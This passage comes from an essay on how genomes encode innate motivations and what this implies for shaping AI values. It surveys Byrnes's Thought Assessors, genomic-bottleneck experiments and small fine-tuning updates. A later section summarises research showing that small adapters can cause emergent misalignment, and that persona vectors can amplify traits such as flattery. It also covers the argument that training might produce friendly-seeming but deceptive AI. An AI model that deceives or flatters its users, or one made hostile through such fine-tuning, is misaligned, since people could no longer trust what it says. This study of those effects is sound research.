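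Pope doubted that this would work for abstract concepts, because they vary too much between people. Adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and that a dead person isn't just asleep or far away. If the aversion were hard-coded, he would expect children to dislike death as soon as they understood it. He also thought people have a good reason to fear death without a special mechanism, since dying would prevent them from getting the other things they want. Turner added that most of the conditions on the list are learned concepts too, so the genome would first need a way to locate them.

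For death, Pope's explanation is simpler and fits what he says about children. Stored conditions seem more promising when they refer to the senses. One commenter suggested that the brain could remember the face it saw most often in infancy, or the faces of people who smelled like amniotic fluid. Either method would be a form of proxy matching and would need no stored pictures. Turner agreed that genes could arrange this, but thought it would probably not find the learned concept of "family".

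Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner overlooks the control systems that evolved long before the cortex. These systems help animals find food, avoid danger and reproduce, and even organisms without neurons have some of them. When newer brain regions evolved, they received signals from the older systems through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. Kulveit believes the brain learns about the world partly by predicting these signals. If so, a child who learns what a lion is also learns that lions go with a racing heart, which connects the concept to the older fear system from the start.

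On this view, the genome can specify a goal as a bodily state, such as not being hungry, and leave the brain to learn which objects are food and how to get them. This takes little additional genetic information because the systems that regulate hunger already existed.

Kulveit says anyone can check the idea by thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, which activates the body's fear response. This shows that a learned idea can trigger an old reaction, but proxy matching and reward learning also predict that. A stronger test is whether interfering with the bodily signal weakens the motivation. It seems to in adults, who avoid disgusting pictures less after taking the stomach drug. However, the children that Alladin and colleagues tested avoided such pictures without any measurable change in their stomachs, so the avoidance may not need the bodily signal.

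Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older systems, but he asked how anyone knew that the systems give the genome access to abstract concepts. He also didn't see how they would make love for one's family easier to explain. Hunger has its own bodily state, but it isn't clear which bodily state would distinguish a brother from other people.

### Thought Assessors

Byrnes calls the difficulty a symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how symbols connect to what they stand for. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance whose remark about politics implies that Byrnes is stupid. The remark is unpleasant, he thinks, because people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired. But to understand it, he first had to learn about grammar, politics and the acquaintance.

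His solution is a *Thought Assessor*, a circuit that learns to predict one innate reaction. It works as follows:

1. A fixed circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem produces a reaction, such as cringing, when simple innate detectors pick up a trigger.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning part of the brain and predicts whether the cringe is about to happen.
3. The actual reaction shows whether the prediction was right, and the error adjusts the Thought Assessor's connections. Useful inputs get stronger and useless ones fade.
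4. The prediction travels along a genetically fixed path back to the circuit that produces the reaction, which can then respond to it.

This avoids the problem of location because only the output needs a fixed place. The inputs can come from anywhere, and learning determines which ones affect the output. The fixed circuit never has to represent politics or acquaintances, since a signal on that path always means a cringe is likely.

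The simplest version of such a predictor adds up its inputs. If $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the strength of its connection, the prediction is $p = \sum_i w_i x_i$. When the actual reaction is $r$, each connection changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha (r - p)\, x_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Byrnes's theory doesn't depend on this exact rule.

The scheme can also describe imprinting. In Byrnes's sketch, a simple detector in a gosling's midbrain trains a Thought Assessor to recognise the gosling's mother between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The training then stops permanently, and the gosling gets a reward for being near whatever the Thought Assessor learned to recognise. A commenter objected that this would not work for parents, because children change as they grow. The brain's own concepts also change with learning, so a predictor that stopped training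 would gradually become less accurate.

### From a spider in view to a spider nearby

Seeing a big spider and having good reason to think one is in the room are both signs of danger, but Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that genes can build a detector only for the first. A spider behind the sofa produces no image on the retina, so the brain has to generalize from seeing a spider to believing one is nearby, using what the two situations have in common.

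Suppose three groups of neurons matter, one for "spider", one for "nearby" and one for "in view". When a person sees a spider, all three are active and the innate detector triggers fear, so $r = 1$. If the connections start at zero, the rule above raises each to 1/3. When the person later thinks that a spider is nearby but can't see it, only "spider" and "nearby" are active, so the prediction is 2/3, and at this point the thought is almost as frightening as the sight.

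The outcome depends on how the brain produces its reward signal. If only the innate detector can trigger a negative reward, then thinking of a hidden spider produces none. The actual value of 0 is below the predicted 2/3, so the connections from "spider" and "nearby" weaken each time and eventually fall to 0, while the connection from "in view" rises to 1. The person would then fear only visible spiders, and closing their eyes would end the fear.

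In Byrnes's scheme, the Thought Assessor's prediction also goes into the circuit that produces the reward signal. Suppose this circuit reacts whenever the detector fires or the prediction exceeds 1/2. The thought of a hidden spider then causes real fear and negative reward. Because the reaction happens, the Thought Assessor's connections don't fade. The rest of the brain can learn from the negative reward too, so the person will look behind the sofa or leave the room. Byrnes describes this as generalising before the reward signal rather than after it.

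The drawback is that if the prediction causes the reaction, and the reaction then counts as evidence that the prediction was right, the fear might never fade unless something else can cancel it. Byrnes includes such a mechanism in his sketch of young children's fear of strangers. A simple detector for adult humans triggers fear by default, but if the stranger stays for a while and nothing bad happens, other circuits in the brainstem reduce the fear. The Thought Assessors then learn to expect comfort when that person appears.

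According to The Transmitter, when mice learn that an apparent threat isn't dangerous, lasting changes in part of the subthalamus suppress their instinctive fear response. This is some evidence that a learned signal can act on an innate reaction, as Byrnes's scheme requires. But the mechanism may be different, because Byrnes expects Thought Assessors to be mainly in the extended striatum.

Asterisk describes two further findings. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, where the fly forms associations. This would allow many predictors to learn separately. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird has memorised from its tutor. The response weakens when the bird sings to a potential mate. The memorised song comes from experience, so this reward signal depends on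 something the animal has learned. But a song is a pattern of sound, and a bird may store it in a predictable place, so the finding doesn't show that rewards can attach to abstract ideas.

Byrnes also uses Thought Assessors to explain social feelings. Watching someone get punched in the stomach activates some of the same neurons as being punched, so the Thought Assessor for cringing sends a weak signal. Innate circuits could treat that signal as a sign of what the other person feels and respond with sympathy, envy or pleasure at a rival's pain. But the spider example suggests a problem, because the brain should gradually learn that watching others get punched doesn't hurt. Byrnes acknowledges setting aside some problems with this idea, which he thinks are solvable.

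He also acknowledges that the rest is speculative. He presents his accounts of imprinting and fear of strangers as practice in thinking about such circuits, not as established explanations. He believes in the mechanism behind social feelings partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts.

Turner can accept most of this. By his definition, a gene has direct access to a concept only if it specifies a circuit that detects the concept, and a Thought Assessor isn't specific to any concept until it has learned. A commenter on his essay pointed out that someone else could call the same arrangement direct access by a longer route. The remaining dispute is about how much innate machinery there is. According to Asterisk, Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each with its own innate signal, whereas Pope and Turner expect fairly simple reward circuits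 to be enough.

### Learning about hands and gaze

A computer model demonstrates most clearly that a simple innate cue can train recognition of a much more complex category. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) asked how babies learn to recognise hands and to tell where someone is looking. Both tasks are hard for a computer because hands change shape constantly and the signs of gaze are subtle.

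The model was given unlabeled videos. It had one built-in detector for what Ullman and colleagues call a *mover* event, in which a moving part of the image touches a stationary part and makes it move or change. In everyday scenes, the mover is often a hand. The model used these events as examples to learn what hands look like and where they tend to appear. It could then find hands in still pictures, where the original cue was absent. According to an abstract from the Technion, mover events worked better as a teaching signal than the alternatives.

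The same cue also taught the model about gaze, because people usually look at an object as they reach for it. In the Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, the model took an image of the person's face at the start of each mover event and learned to associate it with the direction of the contact. It already had a face detector, which Ullman and colleagues justified with evidence that babies detect faces before they follow gaze. The model judged the gaze direction of new people nearly as accurately as adults did under similar conditions.

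Slides from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, report that the test used 700 images of eight people, with each person left out of the training in turn, and that the model mainly learned the direction of the head. The Weizmann Institute's *Seeing Like a Baby* therefore seems to overstate the result when it says the computer could follow a glance made with the eyes alone.

Studies of babies support parts of this account. According to *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, babies generally start to follow gaze at about six months, which leaves time to learn it from watching hands. But newborns can already tell whether someone is looking straight at them, so they don't learn everything about gaze this way. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* found that babies follow gaze with different accuracy in horizontal and vertical directions, as a model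 of a learning robot had predicted. Understanding other people's intentions would not obviously produce that difference.

Other results suggest that hands are at least as useful to babies as eyes. *Joint Attention without Gaze Following* found that one-year-olds and their parents often looked at the same object because each followed the other's hands. Hands were also a more precise and stable guide to where the other was looking. This fits the model's assumption that eyes and hands go together, but it also means babies can share attention before they read gaze well. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* describes a study of children aged 3 to 30 months, who looked at hands more when they were doing something complicated. This tendency grew with age, which we would not expect if an interest in hands were fully present from birth.

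The model is consistent with Turner's argument, since its built-in detector needs only an image. It learned categories, not motivations, so it doesn't by itself show how a baby comes to want anything. But a reward attached to the mover detector could pass to the learned category for hands, much as Cannell suggests for imprinting. The detector's rule is short, and nearly all the detail about what hands look like came from the videos.

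### Which motivations need more than a template

Many of the best-established innate motivations start with a signal from the senses. Examples are the motmot's fear of red and yellow rings, the mouse's response to a growing shadow, a baby's rejection of bitter tastes and a male fly's response to 7,11-HD. Genes can connect a fixed detector to each of these signals in advance, so these motivations don't raise Turner's problem. They are strong evidence that selection can install a specific motivation, but weak evidence on whether it can attach one to an abstract idea.

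To become attached to one mother or mate, an animal has to connect an innate motivation to an individual it has learned to recognise. That individual is present while the connection forms, so some form of proxy matching or learned prediction is likely, although nobody has traced the neural wiring.

Human sibling aversion fits the same pattern. If genes could tie this aversion directly to the concept of a relative, the couples in Taiwan's minor marriages should have felt none, because they knew they weren't related. The trigger seems to be early contact, which a brain can detect without understanding kinship. But people in the study by Lieberman and colleagues felt disgust at the mere idea of sex with a sibling, so a link formed through contact must have extended to a thought, as in the spider example.

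Disgust at contamination also goes beyond what the senses detect, because a contaminated glass can look clean. The person has to remember the contact and feel disgust at the memory. A learned prediction of disgust could produce this response, and would help explain why it was weak in young children, who would need to learn which kinds of contact matter before the prediction became reliable.

The evidence for innateness is weakest for the motivations that most need access to abstract concepts. Fear of death may follow from wanting other things, as Pope suggests. Anger at cheats and the desire for status are widespread, but nobody has raised children without the experiences that could teach them. If these motivations are innate, the genome must rely on sensory or bodily cues that lead a child's brain to the right concepts. A genome that carried more information could specify more of these cues,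 but it could not make up for the lack of a reliable early cue for a concept.

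## Experiments with artificial networks

Researchers can use artificial networks to approximate an experiment they can't do on animals, widening or narrowing the channel between selection and the brain to see how motivations change. They can let simulated evolution choose a reward, make a small network generate a large one, or let training change only a few parameters of an already trained network. In each case they can count the numbers that pass through the channel.

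### Rewards shaped by simulated evolution

In 1991, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman created a simulated world with food, obstacles, carnivores, and creatures with limited vision. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network controlled its behavior, and the connections in this network changed with experience. The evaluation network, whose connections stayed fixed for life, rated how good the creature's situation was. If an action led to a better-rated situation, the creature became more likely to repeat it. Simulated genes set the evaluation network and the starting state of the action network.

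The world gave no rewards. Whether creatures died or reproduced was the only information available to selection about which evaluation networks were good. Early generations mostly inherited bad networks, so they could learn to run towards carnivores or to avoid food. Later generations inherited better networks and learned useful behaviour from them within a single life. Populations that could both evolve and learn did better than populations that could do only one.

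The arrangement closely resembles Byrnes's two-level account of the brain, and it shows that deaths and births alone can shape a working reward signal. But the evaluation network responded to simple things in view, not to concepts the creatures had learned. Ackley and Littman also didn't test whether a wider channel would have produced better ratings.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked a more general question in 2009: which reward would evolution choose if it could pick any? They kept the reward $r$, which the animal learns from, separate from the fitness $F(h)$ of the animal's whole life history $h$. The best reward is then

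$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid r\right],$$

where the average covers all the environments the animal might live in and everything it might do there.

In one experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Only eating added to its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried many possible rewards and recorded how much the agent ate over its life. The best rewards penalised thirst, while a reward only for eating did worse because the agent reached food too rarely at first to learn much from it.

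This result bears directly on why animals care about proxies. The researchers searched the possible rewards by computer, so low bandwidth can't explain why a proxy did best. It did best because the learner had a short life and needed earlier guidance. The experiment used a simple simulated world, and the researchers had decided in advance that rewards could depend on hunger and thirst. Still, it shows that a process with ample bandwidth can also select proxies, as the Asterisk essay's point about delayed reproductive signals would suggest.

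More recent searches replace random mutations with better-informed changes. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented Eureka, which uses the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions as short computer programs. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 programs, a simulated robot trains on each, and GPT-4 revises the best one using a summary of the training. After five rounds, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Choosing one program out of 16 supplies at most 4 bits, so five rounds of selection supply at most 20. The summaries add more, but most of the information in the final reward comes from what GPT-4 had already learned about robots and programming, a source that natural selection lacks.

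Evolution can also shape how a network learns. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, built on a rule for changing the strength $w$ of a connection. If the sending neuron has activity $x$ and the receiving neuron has activity $y$, the change is

$$\Delta w = m\,(Axy + Bx + Cy + D).$$

The genome supplies $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. A modulating neuron, modelled on the brain's dopamine neurons, sets the factor $m$ and so controls how strongly the network learns at each moment.

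If every connection has its own four inherited numbers, the genome has to hold more information than the connections it controls. Wang and colleagues instead gave numbers to each neuron and, for each connection, combined those of the sender and the receiver. For 100 neurons connected to 100 others, this reduces the inherited numbers from 40,000 to 800, while the 10,000 connections can still learn. They improved the inherited numbers by simulated evolution, without gradients.

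Each agent began life in a random maze, with random connections, and had to find a goal. In very difficult mazes, agents with 1,300 inherited parameters outperformed agents that used a different kind of network with more than 20,000. The two kinds of network also stored memories differently, so the smaller genome may not explain the better performance, but it evidently didn't prevent it. The agents evolved an ability to learn mazes rather than a new motivation, since the experimenters chose the goal and supplied feedback about it.

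### Large networks from small genomes

The phrase "genomic bottleneck" comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. He argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the genome encodes most animal behaviour and must do so in compressed form. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists behaviours that any such compression must preserve, including mice's response to looming shadows and newly hatched turtles' crawl towards the sea.

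Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small "genome" network to generate a large one, to test how much a network can be compressed and still work. In their digit-reading experiment, each neuron in the large network has a ten-bit label. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Running it for every pair produces the whole large network. The labels loosely imitate the surface molecules on real neurons that help growing fibres find their targets.

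Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The large network practises its task for a short time.
2. The genome network learns to predict the resulting connection strengths.
3. The genome network generates a new large network, which is only an approximate copy of the old one.
4. The new network practises, and the cycle repeats. For digit reading, Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 cycles.

A connection pattern that the small genome network can't reproduce disappears in the third step. Over many cycles, the large network therefore settles on patterns that work and are simple enough for the genome network to reproduce.

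The table gives the performance of newly generated networks before any practice. The image tasks have ten categories, so guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Compression | Before learning | Full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Classifying colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
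| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3,500-fold | Near trained level | Reference level |
| Moving a simulated cheetah forward | 4.9-fold | Near trained level | Reference level |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths of a digit-reading network, its score before learning fell to chance. The genome network must therefore have captured how the strengths were arranged, not just their typical size.

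The most compressed digit reader needed 613 numbers in its genome. At 32 bits per number, that is about 20,000 bits, though lower precision might work nearly as well. Picking out the motmot's coloured rings took only about 20 bits, but that estimate assumed a visual system that could already tell colours and patterns apart, whereas the digit reader's genome had to specify how to turn raw pixels into categories. Even so, Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes could hold about 3,000 genomes of this size, so the genome could have room for many templates more complex than a growing shadow.

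Reading digits, however, is a skill rather than a motivation. An engineer could turn it into something like a motivation by connecting the output for "seven" to a reward. That would take very little extra information, because the position of this output is fixed in advance. The experiment therefore avoids the problem Turner raised about concepts whose position in the brain varies.

An inherited design can hinder learning in a new environment. Shuvaev and colleagues took networks with inherited digit-reading connections and trained them to recognise clothing. These networks learned more slowly than networks with random connections, apparently because they had to unlearn the digits first. In a test with photographs, inheriting the first two layers helped a network learn to read house numbers, but inheriting the last two slowed it down. The early layers detect general features of images, whereas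 the late layers are specific to the original categories. If animals have a similar split, their inherited senses would remain useful when the world changes, but their inherited targets might not.

The simulated cheetah suggests that a narrow genome can sometimes help. It was rewarded for forward speed, and uncompressed networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide along on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks from the compressed genome moved normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones, because tumbling and sliding no longer worked well.

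The narrow genome favoured simpler ways of reaching the goal, and these happened to be closer to what the designers intended. It didn't define the goal more precisely, since both kinds of network had the same reward. A simple solution could equally be one that the designers dislike. The experiments used only fivefold compression and four runs for the main learning curves, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

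Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the same idea to a network made of repeated modules. The network receives a sequence of binary digits and has to remember the most recent digits. In one task it must determine whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s, and in the other whether the latest digit matches an earlier one. Once the network exceeds 98% accuracy at one sequence length, the researchers add a copy of the module to handle a longer sequence.

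The connections inside each module are copies, so only the connections between modules have to be specified separately. Hamidi and colleagues either trained those connections directly or used a small genome network to generate them. With 80 neurons per module and sequences of up to 40 digits, direct training must set 243,200 connections between modules. By a rough count from its design, the genome network has about 3,000 parameters, about 80 times fewer. Adding modules makes the directly trained network steadily larger but barely changes the size of the genome network.

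Both methods solved equally difficult tasks. In networks with smaller modules, the generated connections withstood random damage better than directly trained ones. They were also much more alike from one module to the next, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. This repetition resembles the cortex as Chen and Macosko describe it.

This experiment has no equivalent of the digit reader's score before learning, because the connections that read out the answer always had to be learned from experience. Some genome networks also took much longer than others to start solving the tasks, depending on their random starting values.

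In both studies, the genome was small but information flowed into it very quickly, because the researchers used gradient descent to improve the genome network as well as the large one. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method passes on what a network learned during its life, which DNA can't do. The experiments therefore show that a small store of information can specify a capable network, but not that selection could fill that store at one bit per generation. They are evidence about storage capacity and description length rather than bandwidth.

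### Thirteen parameters

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, a stage known as *pretraining*. Developers then adjust its behaviour with further training on a smaller set of examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. Researchers often leave the model's original parameters alone during fine-tuning and train a small add-on, or *adapter*. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of connection strengths, a common type of adapter changes it to

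$$W' = W + AB,$$

where $A$ is a tall, narrow table and $B$ is a short, wide one. In a *rank-one* adapter, $A$ has one column and $B$ has one row. Changing a table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns then takes only $d + k$ numbers instead of $d \times k$.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller. Their adapter has the form

$$W' - W = U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

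The tables $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the main directions in which the table $W$ already acts, and the $P_i$ are fixed random tables. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. All the model's layers can share the same $v_i$, so the whole update can consist of a single number.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. The model attempted each maths problem several times, and the only feedback was whether each final answer was right. Training just 13 parameters raised its average score on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. In an earlier study, training all 7.6 billion produced a score of 55.2%. Training 13 parameters therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement from full training, and training 196 achieved 87%.

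An update of 13 parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 208 bits. Training used 8,523 problems with eight attempts at each, repeated three times, so the model received about 205,000 right-or-wrong verdicts. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so training provided up to nearly a thousand times as much information as the update could hold. The model still improved considerably.

Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked answers, did worse with such small updates. With 120 trained parameters, the model scored 95% on a set of school maths problems after reinforcement learning but only 84% after supervised training. Morris and colleagues give two different starting scores for this model, 76% in the text and 88% in a table, so the size of the improvements is unclear, but the comparison between the two methods doesn't depend on the starting score.

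Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the information is about. A worked answer contains far more bits than a verdict, but many concern wording and other details that don't affect correctness. The model has no way to separate these from the details that matter, so a small update wastes capacity on them. The little information in a verdict all concerns success. Natural selection is similar, because survival and reproduction carry little information about an animal beyond how well it did. If this explanation is right, a count of bits can overstate the advantage of a wide channel. However, supervised training caught up when the updates had a million parameters or more.

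The small update probably didn't teach the model much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, as we would expect if they had more knowledge to draw on. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining, which would make them unusually easy to adjust.

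### Small updates and broad dispositions

Research on *emergent misalignment* bears more directly on values than better maths scores, which show a change in skill. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o did this in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions.

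Other researchers soon found that a rank-one adapter could produce the same effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training one on risky financial advice. The largest tables in this model connect 5,120 units with 13,824, so a rank-one adapter for one table has at most about 19,000 numbers, compared with nearly 15 billion in the whole model. Rao and colleagues asked eight harmless questions 50 times each, had another language model score the answers, and found that the share of misaligned answers rose sharply.

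The change was broad but less stable than it first appeared. When Rao and colleagues then trained the model on safe financial advice, it seemed to recover after only 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice no longer affected it. They later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again, so the earlier result had depended partly on answer length.

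Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a standard test of whether models comply with dangerous requests, so the model also hadn't become harmful in every way. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately in eight models, using 13 sets of training examples. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, which means a single percentage poorly describes which disposition the training has changed.

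Financial advice is a narrow subject, but the effects reached well beyond it. Rao and colleagues also trained a much larger adapter, with thousands of times as many numbers, and it produced broad misalignment too. More capacity wasn't enough to confine the change to finance, which suggests that the effects didn't spread merely because a few thousand numbers can encode "give bad answers" but not "give bad answers about money". The training examples included no good behavior on other subjects, so a broad change fitted them as well as a narrow one.

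In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such a disposition to a single direction in a model's internal activity. They instructed a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. They averaged one layer's activity in each case and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, called a *persona vector*, is a list of numbers (3,584 of them for Qwen2.5-7B). Adding the vector to the layer's activity while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. When fine-tuning shifted a model's activity along a persona vector, the model usually showed more of the trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

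The 2025 forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that an adapter in a single layer was enough to misalign a model with 32 billion parameters. A vector extracted from that adapter reproduced only part of the effect in the original model. Producing the full effect therefore seems to take more than adding one direction at one layer, but far less than changing the whole model.

### Before and after the concepts form

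All these small updates depend on pretraining. In the notation used for fruit flies, they show that $K(x \mid m)$ is small when $m$ is a trained language model, but not that $K(x)$ is small, since $m$ includes everything the model learned from trillions of words. A persona vector needs only a short recipe because the model can already follow a request to flatter someone.

The language model experiments also avoid Turner's problem. An adapter changes a network that has already formed its concepts, so training can locate them. A persona vector from one model would probably be useless in another that began with different random connections, but it is more likely to carry over between models that share the same pretraining.

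The simulated creatures of Ackley and Littman are more like animals, since they inherit their evaluation networks before they learn, but those networks respond only to what is in view. A closer test would combine the two approaches by fixing a small reward specification before training, letting several networks learn rich concepts from different random starts, and checking whether they all came to value the same abstract thing. Researchers could then vary the size of the specification. If the networks' values matched more closely with a larger specification, size would be limiting precision. If they matched equally poorly at every size, the networks more likely lacked a cue connecting the specification to the right concept.

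## What follows for training AI

The animal evidence weakens the hope that gradient descent will give AI more exact values than evolution gave animals just because it can convey more information, since many of animals' errors have other likely causes. But it supports the hope that developers can shape an AI's values with a short specification, as the genome seems to do for animals through their reward machinery. Both inferences have problems, and people who know the same facts about evolution disagree about what those facts imply for AI.

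### What the wider channel carries

Gradient descent corrects billions of parameters at once, but for values, what matters is how much those corrections depend on what the developers want. Let $V$ be the values the developers intend, $D$ everything they put into training, including examples and rewards, and $\theta$ the trained parameters. If training depends on $V$ only through $D$, then the mutual information between the intended values and the parameters obeys

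$$I(V;\theta) \le I(V;D).$$

The data processing inequality implies that a network can't hold more information about the intended values than its training material does, however many parameters it has.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks can supply very little of that information. An agent that works for hours and then receives a pass or a fail gets at most one bit, the same as Kimura's 1961 limit for a whole generation of selection. Developers can make up for this with hundreds of thousands of pass-or-fail results. But if the grading rewards the wrong thing, more results will only fit the network more closely to it.

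People have written a great deal about what they value, so a language model learns concepts such as honesty during pretraining, before developers try to make it honest. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, but a genome can't use this shortcut if Turner is right. This is a good reason to think a short specification could work in AI, though it doesn't come from the animal evidence. Human writing also describes fraud in detail, so a model that understands honesty isn't necessarily honest.

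### Choosing the data and the rewards

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope accepts that the genome limits how much information evolution can pass on, but his optimism about AI depends more on another difference between evolution and AI training. Like CuriousApe11, he argues that selection shapes only the learning process, whereas gradient descent shapes what the network learns. He compares evolution to someone trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage at take-off.

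On this account, people's indifference to inclusive fitness is no reason to expect AI to be indifferent to human values, because our ancestors had no concept of fitness, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values before its training ends.

Pope applies the same reasoning to ice cream. Yudkowsky presents our liking for it as a motivation that evolved for honey and meat and then went wrong in a new environment. Pope replies that a modern child is a new learner, not an ancestral human in new surroundings. The child's reward circuits respond to ice cream, so the child learns to like it. He concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this may be hard, because developers often use trained reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

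In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that to repeat the way human abilities suddenly outpaced evolution, a developer would have to build a learner whose reward doesn't depend on human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks this two-level arrangement also explains why human values diverged from inclusive fitness, and that no sensible developer would copy it.

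Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, have argued that developers play the role in AI training that the innate reward system plays in the brain, because they can change an AI's parameters directly. Byrnes objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain removing it. He also pointed out that an AI that keeps learning while it works will soon differ from the one that passed the safety tests. Belrose saw no reason to expect the human reward system to remove every secret desire, and suggested that developers let the AI learn during the tests.

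Pope's argument is a convincing reason not to predict what AI will do from humans' use of contraception. But if the two-level arrangement makes evolution's failures a poor guide to AI, then the successes optimists might cite, such as the motmot's precise fear of coral snakes, are a poor guide too.

Selective breeding may be a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, because breeders, like developers, decide what to select for. Dogs have lived with people for around 10,000 years, or about 5,000 generations if each lasts two years. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 5,000 bits, and at a hundredth of a bit, only 50. Breeders can select more strongly than nature does, but they still work through a genome. Many modern breeds nevertheless hardly ever attack people unprompted. Wolves and dogs both inherit behavior through a similarly narrow genome, so a change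 in what people selected for probably explains more of the difference between them than any change in bandwidth.

Dog breeders had an advantage, though, because wolves were already social. They have also tested dogs only in ordinary life, where a dog has little power over its owner. One person who favours comparing dog breeding to AI training has worried that superintelligent dogs might replace people with companions that suited the dogs better.

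### Whether a narrow channel favoured friendliness

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suspect that the genome's low bandwidth helped make people kind. They explain why in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In ancestral groups, people did better if they looked like good friends. Genes that made people care about their friends were a simple way to produce that appearance, whereas instructions for faking it in every situation would have needed too many genes. Gradient descent can give a model an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly behaviour without any real friendliness.

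If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the wider channel is a disadvantage. But a genome wouldn't need to contain instructions for lying. It could reward whatever wins trust and food, and leave the brain to learn which lies succeed, just as a chick's genome leaves the brain to learn what its mother looks like. Yudkowsky and Soares also give an explanation for human honesty that doesn't depend on bandwidth. Our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe.

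A narrow genome isn't enough to produce kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention lions, which routinely kill other lions' cubs so they can have more of their own. They also doubt that evolution would produce human values again if it started over from something like a jellyfish, so they treat the genome's size as only one of several causes.

Pope disputes the premise that evolution favours simple solutions more strongly than gradient descent does. He notes that gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simplicity, and he would not expect either method to find simpler functions if both trained the same network. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters, although the network had nearly 30 million. This shows what a small update can achieve, but developers don't usually restrict training this way, so it doesn't show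 that ordinary training finds small solutions.

The simulated cheetah experiment is some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because networks built from a compressed genome ran normally while uncompressed ones often tumbled. But running is a skill rather than a value, so a better test would train models to appear honest, using updates of different sizes, and then put them in situations where nobody would notice a lie. If a narrow channel favours real honesty, the models trained with smaller updates should lie less often.

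### Motivations that selection could afford

Miller, who criticised shard theory, sees animals as proof that genes can produce brains that serve those genes. In his view, this happened because different reward circuits arose in vast numbers of animals over more than 500 million years. Animals that found predators attractive died, and today's animals descend from the ones whose circuits worked. But he is cautious about applying this to AI, because developers can't risk nearly so many failures.

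The reward circuits of living animals show that good circuits are possible, but not how likely a new attempt is to succeed. If only one new circuit in a thousand had worked, biologists would still find working circuits in nearly every living animal, just as they would if nine in ten had worked.

Byrnes replied that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, even ones an engineer would find easy, so the number of failures doesn't show that the problem is hard. He is right, but it doesn't follow that animals' success is evidence that the problem is easy.

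There is a similar difficulty with cost. If selection can spend $r$ bits per generation on a motivation for $n$ generations, it can install the motivation $x$ only if

$$K(x \mid m) \le rn,$$

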